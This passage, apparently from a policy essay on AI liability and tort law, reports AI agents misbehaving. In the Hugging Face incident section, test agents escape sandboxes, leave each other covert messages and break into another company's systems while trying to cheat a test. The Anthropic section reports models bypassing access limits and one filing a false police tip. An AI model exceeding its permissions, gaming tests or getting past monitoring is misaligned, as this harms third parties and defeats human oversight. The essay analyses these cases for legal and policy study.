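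### What only the deployer knows

A developer cannot use any of these measures to determine whether an action is appropriate in a particular organisation. In the earlier example of the contract program, the developer's filters can examine the text of a contract, but only the law firm knows whether the client agreed to have it processed, whether the paralegal works on that case, and whether a partner must approve a draft before it goes to the other side.

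Wang (2026) notes in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that developers often cannot see local regulations, contractual obligations, the status of the other party, the internal chain of approval, or how much commercial damage an action could do. Developers know more than deployers do about how they trained the model, what the tests found and which signs of catastrophic risk to look for. Wang concludes that developers should have strong authority over dangerous capabilities, while deployers should have the final say over individual actions. Wang works for a company and recommends an approval scheme from similar earlier work, but the point about who knows what does not depend on that scheme.

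Two vending machine experiments show why a developer's own tests cannot replace the deployer's judgment. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its offices. The shop lost money at first, but did much better with improved models and a second AI agent as "CEO". The same system then went to the offices of the Wall Street Journal, where, with different people around it, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

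The deployer also decides what the system can access. If a law firm gives an AI agent permission to read contracts but not to send emails, the agent should not be able to leak a contract by email, even if it misbehaves. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing information gaps between the company that trains a model, the company that builds a system on it and the organisation that uses the system. This is a good reason to put duties on deployers, but weak support for putting duties only on them, since a law firm cannot test a model for bioweapons knowledge or inspect its training.

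### What changes when developers publish the weights

Once the weights are public, requests no longer pass through the developer's servers, and people who run a copy can remove its safeguards.

| Measure | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out hazardous data | Works unless users supply the information | Persists at first, and takes effort to undo |
| Training refusals | Stops plain requests, fails against some deception | Users can remove them |
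| Filtering requests | Blocks most attempts on narrow subjects | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to filter |
| Monitoring accounts | Finds some abuse, often late | The developer has no accounts to watch |
| Vetting customers | Works if the developer can check who they are | Anyone can download a copy |
| Withholding release | Possible even after launch | Possible only before publication |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much depends on the decision to publish a model's weights. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart released a joint assessment. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations, although it was less capable than the best closed models. Moonshot could still have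 withheld the weights when the assessment came out, four days before its planned deadline.

Moonshot leaves part of the work of constraining its model to deployers. In its release notes, it warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and advises anyone who needs it to stay within set boundaries to impose explicit constraints. That is sensible advice for a bank, but a criminal group has no reason to follow it.

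So the critics' premise is largely false for hosted models. It is largely true for models whose weights are already public, but their developers had control until they chose to publish the weights.

### The Hugging Face incident

A model can also cause harm when no one with bad intentions is using it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing open models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a detailed account.

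OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in software to retrieve a hidden answer. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. To find out what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. It placed them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The sandboxes were supposed to have no internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. The agents exploited flaws in this server to get onto the internet. They also used the server to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

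On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the others. By 12 July, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers. They obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The agents were largely looking for ways to cheat on the test. Most already had the correct answers, but kept going because the published description of ExploitGym mentioned a second check on how an agent had found its answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the intrusion did not help them.

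Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company could tell an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model powered it. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July and linked it to the breach the next day.

OpenAI wrote that the agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed". Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying that the models went rogue. In their view, the models were following human instructions to find complex paths through a computer system. They blame human failures, because OpenAI had disabled safeguards and had not isolated the test properly. They are right about the human failures, but OpenAI's later account makes it hard to say that the agents simply followed instructions. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized"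 and then carried on. Other agents read the message board and declined to take part.

On either reading, the precautions that failed were OpenAI's. The company later found that running the models with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI was not running its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning on these tests, and it says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. One internal team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

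A defender of use-based rules could reply that OpenAI was the user here, and that the law can deal with careless users. But laws against hacking are mostly aimed at people who intend to break in, and nobody at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face. A rule requiring OpenAI to contain and monitor its models during testing would fit the case well, but it would regulate development, which a16z rejects in its slogan. A law that took effect only on release would also not have covered the incident, because the main model was never released to the public.

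### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes similar trouble on a smaller scale, in four cases where Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment online. This makes the behaviour look more like a misunderstanding, and Anthropic thinks it is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. However, when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

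The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, were milder. The company sorted them into four groups. Claude had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website;
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

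Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached a detective.

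This incident is weak evidence of catastrophic risk, since the harm was slight and the model was not a frontier one, but it is better evidence of where a rule against misuse fails. A person who sends police a false tip can be prosecuted because they know it is false. Here, Anthropic's staff had set a harmless task and did not know about the tip. There was also no outside customer or separate deployer to hold responsible, because Anthropic filled both roles itself.

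Anthropic also controlled the remedies. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program, built after the July incidents, that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets online, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The program might not have caught the police tip, because Claude did not need to escape to send it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable, but they could not have shortened it because they did not know the tip existed until Anthropic contacted them.

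## When does existing law hold a maker liable for what others do with its product?

A company that could have prevented a crime is not automatically liable to the victims. In the United States, its liability depends mainly on tort law. Judges in each state have developed this law case by case, and it covers new technologies by default. Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

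Suppose a man who cannot program gets a hosted model to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. He attacks a hospital. Doctors who cannot open a patient's records give her a drug she is allergic to, and she dies. The attacker lives abroad and has no assets that a court can seize, so her family sues the developer, which had released the model without testing whether it could help with hacking. The family must prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused her death, that the connection was close enough to count in law (*proximate cause*), and that the law compensates this kind of damage.

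### Duty and breach

Duty is usually the easiest of these to prove. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law that judges often follow, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. The duty extends to strangers, so it doesn't matter that the patient never used the model. But judges can exempt whole categories of conduct on policy grounds. As Ramakrishnan notes, they have ruled that car dealers don't have to check whether customers have valid driving licences, even though some customers will predictably drive badly. A judge could exempt developers in a similar way if they feared that lawsuits would force useful models off the market.

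It also matters how the family frames its complaint. American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from others. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the California Supreme Court made an exception, holding that a psychotherapist may have to protect a person whom a patient has threatened. The family needs such an exception if it complains only that the developer failed to warn the hospital, but if it complains that the developer's model wrote the ransomware, it can rely on the ordinary duty of care, because the developer's own conduct helped to create the risk.

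A developer breaches its duty if it fails to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a filter would cost $20 million a year, counting the honest work it would block, and would reduce the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It would prevent an expected loss of $50 million a year, so a careful developer would install it.

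In practice, nobody can estimate the probability of such an attack that precisely, and California's standard jury instruction tells jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and often treat a breach of a safety statute as even stronger evidence. If the other frontier developers all test their models for hacking ability, a developer that skipped the tests would struggle to defend itself. One that ran them and installed a good filter would have a decent defence, even if the attacker got past the filter.

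The family may struggle to find an expert to explain this to a jury. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent specialists used to work at the large AI companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models. He proposes that when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself, the jury should be allowed to infer negligence from the malfunction alone. This would probably help less where a criminal tricked the model, since even a careful developer cannot prevent every trick.

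### Factual cause

The family must also show that the patient would have lived if the developer had been careful. If the attacker could just as easily have bought ransomware from another criminal or used an equally capable foreign model, the developer's carelessness made no difference. This reasoning applies the idea of marginal risk to a single attack.

The family must connect the death to the particular thing the developer did wrong, not just show that the model was necessary to the attack. If the developer skipped its tests, the family must show that testing would have revealed the danger and led to better safeguards that would have stopped this attacker.

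Records of the attacker's conversations would help the victims if the developer hosted the model. With an open-weight model, there may be no such records, and the victims might never learn which model the attacker used.

Judges sometimes relax the burden of proof when a strict rule would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. Ramakrishnan cites Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), in which a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors prescribed too high a dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. A family with strong evidence of carelessness could ask a court to relax the burden of proof in the same way.

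### When someone else's crime ends liability

In a lawsuit, the misuse objection comes up under proximate cause. The developer will argue that the attack was a *superseding cause*, a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Courts used to be quite receptive to this argument. In a Kentucky case from 1910, a railway had carelessly spilled petrol in a street and a man had dropped a lighted match. The court ruled that the railway could be liable for the explosion if the man had been careless, but not if he had caused it on purpose, because the railway did not have to anticipate malice.

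Most modern courts ask whether the crime was foreseeable. The Second Restatement, from 1965, adds that if someone's conduct is negligent because a crime is likely, the crime does not end their liability. For example, a landlord who leaves a broken lock on the front door can still be liable for a burglary, because the lock is there to keep burglars out.

A closer precedent for AI is United States v. Stevens, which the Florida Supreme Court decided in 2008. Robert Stevens, a photo editor, died in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, and his widow alleged that the anthrax had come from a government laboratory with poor security. The court held that a laboratory handling material this dangerous owes a duty of care to the people a thief might kill with it. Ramakrishnan uses the case to argue that a developer who guards its model weights badly could be liable for what a thief does with them.

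Van der Merwe and colleagues think that companies' own warnings about misuse are evidence that it is foreseeable. A developer that publishes a safety plan for cyberattacks can hardly claim, when sued over one, that nobody could have expected it. The industry's two objections are therefore in some tension. Calling a danger speculative may help a company in a legislature, but the same company may need to show a court how seriously it took that danger.

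Foreseeable misuse does not always make a developer liable. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Some students will foreseeably turn to crime, but he finds it highly implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing the model. A reasonable developer would still offer programming lessons, so doing so does not breach its duty of care.

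Courts will not all draw these lines in the same place. Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey write in RAND's 2024 primer, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, that most courts hold people liable for negligently enabling foreseeable harm by others, but that states may differ (quoted in barnoldlaw (2024), *AI Liability*). Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that foreseeability is pliable, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

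### Damage and very large harms

Negligence law clearly covers harms like the patient's death. But suppose the ransomware had also shut down payment systems and closed 10,000 shops for a week. The shops would have lost money without suffering physical damage, and negligence law compensates purely economic losses only in narrow circumstances. Several frontier safety laws define catastrophic risk to include a billion dollars in damage, yet many victims of a cyberattack that large might have no negligence claim.

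Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider an "enormous" or "indeterminate" amount unfair. The damages may also exceed everything the developer owns, which weakens its incentive to prevent the harm. Cases can take years or decades, and most viable claims end in a settlement, which gives the victims money but leaves the legal question open. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore consider tort law a useful addition to regulation but not a substitute for it.

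### Product liability

The family could also sue under product liability law, which applies to companies that sell or distribute defective products. The law recognises three kinds of defect. A *manufacturing defect* is a flaw in one item, like a cracked bottle, and will rarely matter here because a flaw in a model usually affects every copy. A *warning defect* is a failure to tell users about a danger, but a warning would not have deterred the man who attacked the hospital. The family's remaining option is to claim a *design defect*.

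Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test fits a claim by a chatbot's user better than a claim by a hospital patient who never used it. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits and considers whether a safer alternative was feasible. In California, once the patient's family has shown that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the developer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The family would propose a version of the model with a better filter, and the developer would reply that the filter would also block people who defend hospitals.

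Product liability is therefore only partly strict, since its risk-utility test is nearly the same as the test for negligence. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favours product liability because it focuses on defects in the product and not on the developer's practices, which are often hard for outsiders to see. But sometimes the practices are the problem. For example, employees who ignore an alert about a dangerous account may be negligent even though nothing is wrong with the model's design.

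The law is also unsettled on whether a model is a product. The traditional examples of products are physical goods. In 1991, a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, in a case where two people had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that courts mostly seemed to exclude software too, unless it was part of a physical object.

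The most important ruling on AI so far came a year later in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, and the judge denied its motion to dismiss. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the app counts as a product only where the defect lies in its design, not in the ideas or expressions it contains. A missing age check is a matter of design, while instructions for making a poison look more like the contents of the mushroom encyclopedia, although a lawyer could argue that the lack of a filter to block them is a design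 defect.

Other courts have disagreed about whether software in general is a product. In litigation over teenagers and social media, two judges, both in California, reached different conclusions. The federal judge treated some features of the platforms as products, while the state judge refused to do so but let negligence claims continue. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model state bill that would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

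Even such a law would not cover everything, because product liability generally requires a sale or other commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan argues that this excludes stolen weights, models used only inside the company, and many open-weight releases. Such a law would not have helped Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI never released the main model involved. Negligence law could apply. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had described a rather similar case, in which a model writes a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes and damages machines around the world. Hugging Face would still have to show that it suffered a kind of damage that negligence law compensates.

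### What does a component maker owe?

Ng compared a general model to an electric motor, and tort law already has a rule for makers of components such as motors. They are liable if the component itself is defective, or if they took a substantial part in building it into a defective product. Otherwise, the maker of the finished product is responsible. In O'Neil v. Crane Co. (2012), the California Supreme Court refused to hold valve and pump makers liable for asbestos in parts that others had made and used with their products. The court doubted that manufacturers could insure against the unknown dangers of every product that might be used with theirs.

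This rule supports Ng when the deployer makes the mistake. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient is misdiagnosed, the university may be liable, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to distrust the university. But the rule doesn't give developers general immunity. A model that readily helps with weapons might be defective before anyone builds on it, and a developer that sells its own chatbot also makes the finished product. Ramakrishnan says the view that developers should have no liability for enabling misuse is indefensible, both as a reading of the law and as a policy.

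The *Garcia* case also tested this boundary, because Garcia sued Google as well as Character Technologies, alleging that Google had contributed to the technology. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that Google remained in the case. Mealey's report *Judge* (2025) overstates the ruling by describing it as imputing liability to Google. A judge who denies a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

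People who use dynamite or keep tigers are strictly liable for the damage, however careful they were, because these activities are abnormally dangerous. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues for treating frontier AI development in much the same way. Courts would probably resist, because they rarely add to the list of such activities and have generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell a dangerous object, such as a gun, rather than use it.

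### Guns

Gun makers are an obvious comparison, since a customer's deliberate crime comes between the maker and the victim. State courts used to disagree about whether gun makers could be held liable. New York's highest court ruled in 2001 that they owed no duty to people shot with illegally acquired handguns, but a year later Ohio's highest court let Cincinnati's suit against gun makers proceed.

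Congress then passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most civil suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. One exception allows suits against a company that knowingly breaks a law on the sale or marketing of guns. Mexico sued under this exception, alleging that American gun companies had aided illegal sales to traffickers. In Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that supplying dealers while knowing that some of them break the law is not enough, because aiding a crime requires participating in it and wanting it to succeed.

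No comparable federal statute protects AI developers, so the closest parallel is gun law before 2005, when a gun maker's liability for what others did with its products depended on the state. The case for liability is stronger for AI developers in one respect, because they can train a model to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use a model they host, while a gun maker has no similar control over a pistol it has sold. But a model has far more harmless uses than a pistol, which gives judges a stronger reason to worry that liability would discourage its sale.

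### Online platforms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of content that someone else provided. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Facebook. This protection fits AI poorly, because a chatbot composes its own answers. A developer might have a better claim to it when its chatbot only repeats a passage from somebody's website. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that neither Section 230 nor any other law protects software in general.

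Twitter v. Taamneh (2023) is more helpful to developers. An Islamic State gunman killed a man in an Istanbul nightclub, and the man's family sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding terrorism. The companies knew that the group used their platforms, and their algorithms recommended its posts to people who might like them. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the claim, reasoning that the companies treated the group like any other user and had not consciously taken part in the attack.

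A developer can likewise point out that it offers the same service to everyone. But a recommendation algorithm only chooses among existing posts, while a chatbot can answer an attacker's questions about his own plan. This makes the chatbot's help more specific, although it doesn't show that anyone at the company knew about the plan.

### Copying technology

In Sony v. Universal (1984), film studios tried to hold Sony liable for copying by people who used its Betamax video recorder. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that selling a copying device does not make a company liable if the device is capable of substantial lawful uses. Nearly every general AI model would pass that test. The comparison works best for open-weight models, because a developer that has published a model's weights, like Sony after it sold a recorder, has little control over how people use the product.

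A hosted model looks more like the internet service in Cox v. Sony. Record companies had sent Cox, a US internet provider, many notices about customers who illegally shared music, and a jury awarded the companies $1 billion in 2019. In March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, either by encouraging infringement or by offering a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing was not enough.

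*Smith & Wesson*, *Taamneh* and *Cox* all concerned liability for helping with someone else's wrong, which requires more than carelessness. AI developers would almost always defeat such a claim, since they neither encourage terrorism nor build their models for it. But the rule does not cover negligence claims like the one from the hospital patient's family, which does not allege that the developer wanted the attack to succeed. A state judge could still borrow the Supreme Court's reasoning when deciding whether developers should have a duty of care at all. The three rulings therefore make aiding-and-abetting claims much harder to win, and negligence claims perhaps a little harder.

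### The lawsuits against AI developers

Suits against AI companies have multiplied since *Garcia*. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 30 of the suits against OpenAI were new ones over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Reports up to early December 2026 describe complaints, motions and settlements in the main cases, but no verdict.

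| Case | Alleged harm | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Suicide of a 14-year-old user | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Suicide of a teenage user | Complaint in August 2025; OpenAI denied the claims in November |
| First County Bank v. OpenAI | A user's killing of his mother | Complaint in December 2025 |
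| Florida State University suits | A user's campus shooting in April 2025 | OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss at least one suit |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | A user's school shooting in February 2026 | OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss |

The judge in *Garcia* dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally caused emotional distress, but let several others continue, including one for wrongful death. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that she also refused to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. The parties settled *Garcia* and four related cases, so no jury decided whether Character.AI was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling that Character.AI was a product. That ruling does not bind judges in other courts.

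The dispute in *Raine* has so far been mostly about breach and causation. Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and that Adam had a pre-existing mental illness. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

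Both of these cases concern harm to the user, so they provide little guidance on crimes against other people. The shooting cases test the misuse objection much more directly. In the Florida litigation, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a victim's widow's reply that the First Amendment does not protect the company. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) describes another suit, which a survivor filed in August 2026. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a separate suit, in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a personalised plan to murder her husband.

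The facts in the Tumbler Ridge cases are harder for OpenAI. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, injured dozens and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025, after she repeatedly described scenes of gun violence. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, employees discussed whether to call the police, and the company decided against it. She kept using ChatGPT, and the magazine Mother Jones later reported that the chatbot had advised her on evading OpenAI's moderation and on 3D-printing a gun.

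Victims and their relatives accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the Tumbler Ridge shooter. In its motion to dismiss, a fuller version of which became public on 7 December, OpenAI denies having a "special duty to warn" like a psychotherapist's, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the shooter's conversations selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also says that she complained about the newer model that autumn and that her use then fell by more than 90 percent.

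These figures help OpenAI on breach, because they suggest that its safeguards mostly worked. They may hurt it on foreseeability, since a user who triggers 1,800 refusals has given the company plenty of warning. The *Tarasoff* comparison is only part of the case. If ChatGPT gave her practical help with a weapon, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI helped create the danger, which would not require a special duty to warn. They would still have to prove that the help made a difference to the attack. The claim for aiding and abetting looks weaker after *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, because banning her account is hard to reconcile with supporting her plans.

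### Does present law already reach developers?

In principle, a developer in most states can be held liable for carelessly enabling a foreseeable physical attack, even if someone else committed the crime. Midha's "zero liability at the model layer" would therefore change existing law. In California, a 2025 statute also bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

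How often victims would win is much less certain. Their prospects are best when a hosted model gave an attacker specific help he could not have got elsewhere, the company ignored clear warnings, and people were physically hurt. Their prospects are much worse if he used an open-weight model and could have used another instead, or if the losses were purely economic. A ruling on OpenAI's Tumbler Ridge motion would help clarify developers' duties to their users' victims, but a trial judge's decision would not settle the question for other courts.

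## Who can prevent or pay for a catastrophe at the lowest cost?

Legislators can change who pays for harm, whatever courts would decide under existing law. Economists look for the rule that minimizes the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. Guido Calabresi developed this approach in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* explains his argument that the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply, which lawyers call the *least-cost avoider*, should sometimes pay to prevent it. Making that party liable gives it a reason to act and saves others from spending more for the same protection.

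### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a criminal misuses a model to cause $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. The developer can add a safeguard that cuts the chance to 1 in 5,000, which lowers the expected harm to $2 million a year. The safeguard costs $4 million a year and prevents $8 million of expected harm.

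The model's 2,000 deployers could provide the same protection by spending $50,000 each a year, or $100 million in total. That is more than twelve times what it would save. If the developer could not act, doing nothing would be better than requiring this of deployers.

The wrongdoer could prevent the harm at no cost by not attacking anyone, so in that sense critics who want to target misuse have correctly identified who can prevent it at the lowest cost. But he owns only $100,000, a hundred-thousandth of the harm, so the threat of a lawsuit will hardly influence him and the victims will recover almost nothing. Prison may deter some people like him, but the 1 in 1,000 chance already accounts for that deterrence. Of the parties that would respond to liability, the developer can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

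This result depends on the full cost of the safeguard, including the legitimate work it blocks. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* accepts the least-cost avoider principle but warns against applying it bluntly. To bring the risk close to zero, a company might refuse whole categories of requests or make its answers more generic. If the safeguard in the example also cost legitimate users $5 million a year, the total cost would be $9 million and the safeguard would no longer be worth having. The warning therefore matters more for hacking, where filters block a lot of legitimate work, than for biological weapons.

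The result also depends on the initial chance of a catastrophe. If that chance were below 1 in 2,000, the safeguard would cost more than it saved. The developer would still be the cheapest avoider, but there would be no good reason for the law to require this safeguard.

### Biased lending

When the harm depends on context, deployers can prevent it at a lower cost than the developer. Suppose 100 of the deployers are lenders that use the model to assess loan applications, and biased decisions cost applicants $8 million a year. Each lender can check its decisions for bias and correct them for $50,000, which comes to $5 million for all 100. The developer has no access to the applicants' records and doesn't know each lender's products or rules, so it would have to study all 100 lenders, at a cost of perhaps $30 million.

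Here the lenders are the least-cost avoiders. They can also usually afford damages, and a rejected applicant knows which lender to sue. But if the model rates identical applications differently because of the applicant's name, the developer may be better placed to prevent the harm, because it can find and fix the problem once for every lender. The least-cost avoider can therefore differ between precautions, even for the same harm.

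### When liability is enough

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when the threat of paying damages leads companies to take the right amount of care. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, gives the basic model. A company spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises, and an accident causes harm *h*. Society wants to minimise

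x + p(x)h.

Strict liability makes the company minimise the sum of precaution costs and expected harm. Negligence leads to the same result if the court sets the required care at the level that minimises this sum, because meeting the requirement is then the company's cheapest option.

Under negligence, a court has to work out how much care was appropriate, which is difficult with a new technology, whereas under strict liability it needs only to establish the harm and its cause. Negligence also means that a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may do too much of a risky activity.

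In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argues that liability has an advantage over safety regulation when companies know more about the risk than the government does, and a disadvantage when companies cannot pay for the harm or victims are unlikely to sue. Frontier developers generally do know more, but the other two conditions are serious problems for catastrophic misuse, especially with open-weight models, which may leave no record of who used them.

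Administrative cost is harder to assess. Lawsuits cost money only after harm occurs, but Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. Regulators have to be paid even in years without accidents, although they would supervise only a handful of companies under a frontier law.

Legislators can use both liability and regulation. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information about risks and companies may escape paying for harm.

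### Developers can be judgment-proof too

A person or company that cannot pay the damages a court could award is *judgment-proof*. The wrongdoer in the example is judgment-proof, and the developer can be too.

Suppose the developer has $2 billion in assets. An attack that caused $10 billion of harm would bankrupt it, but its owners could lose at most $2 billion. Under strict liability, the safeguard would reduce the company's expected payments by only $1.6 million a year. A company that cared only about money would not spend $4 million on it, even though society would save $8 million. The company would need at least $5 billion in assets for the safeguard to pay for itself.

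The largest developers are worth far more than that, but some catastrophes would cost even more. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use AI to spread an even more destructive virus. Small developers would be unable to pay damages for much smaller harms. This complicates the case for exempting them from frontier laws, because the exemption would rely on liability for the companies where it is weakest.

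Bankruptcy can distort decisions in other ways. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer facing a ruinous claim might take more risks, hoping to earn enough to survive. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that managers tend to ignore such extreme losses instead of investing to prevent them.

Shavell lists remedies including minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and criminal liability. The main proposals for AI differ mostly in how they deal with this problem.

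### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants developers to pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe occurs. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from events too large for anyone to compensate. He would therefore add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked such an event.

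*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a dangerous drug trial. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

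Courts would have to change their practice considerably. They usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they hesitate to award a large multiple of the ordinary damages. Here the multiple would be 200. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. Weil replies that any safety policy relies on such estimates, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed, while a regulator has to decide earlier, with less information.

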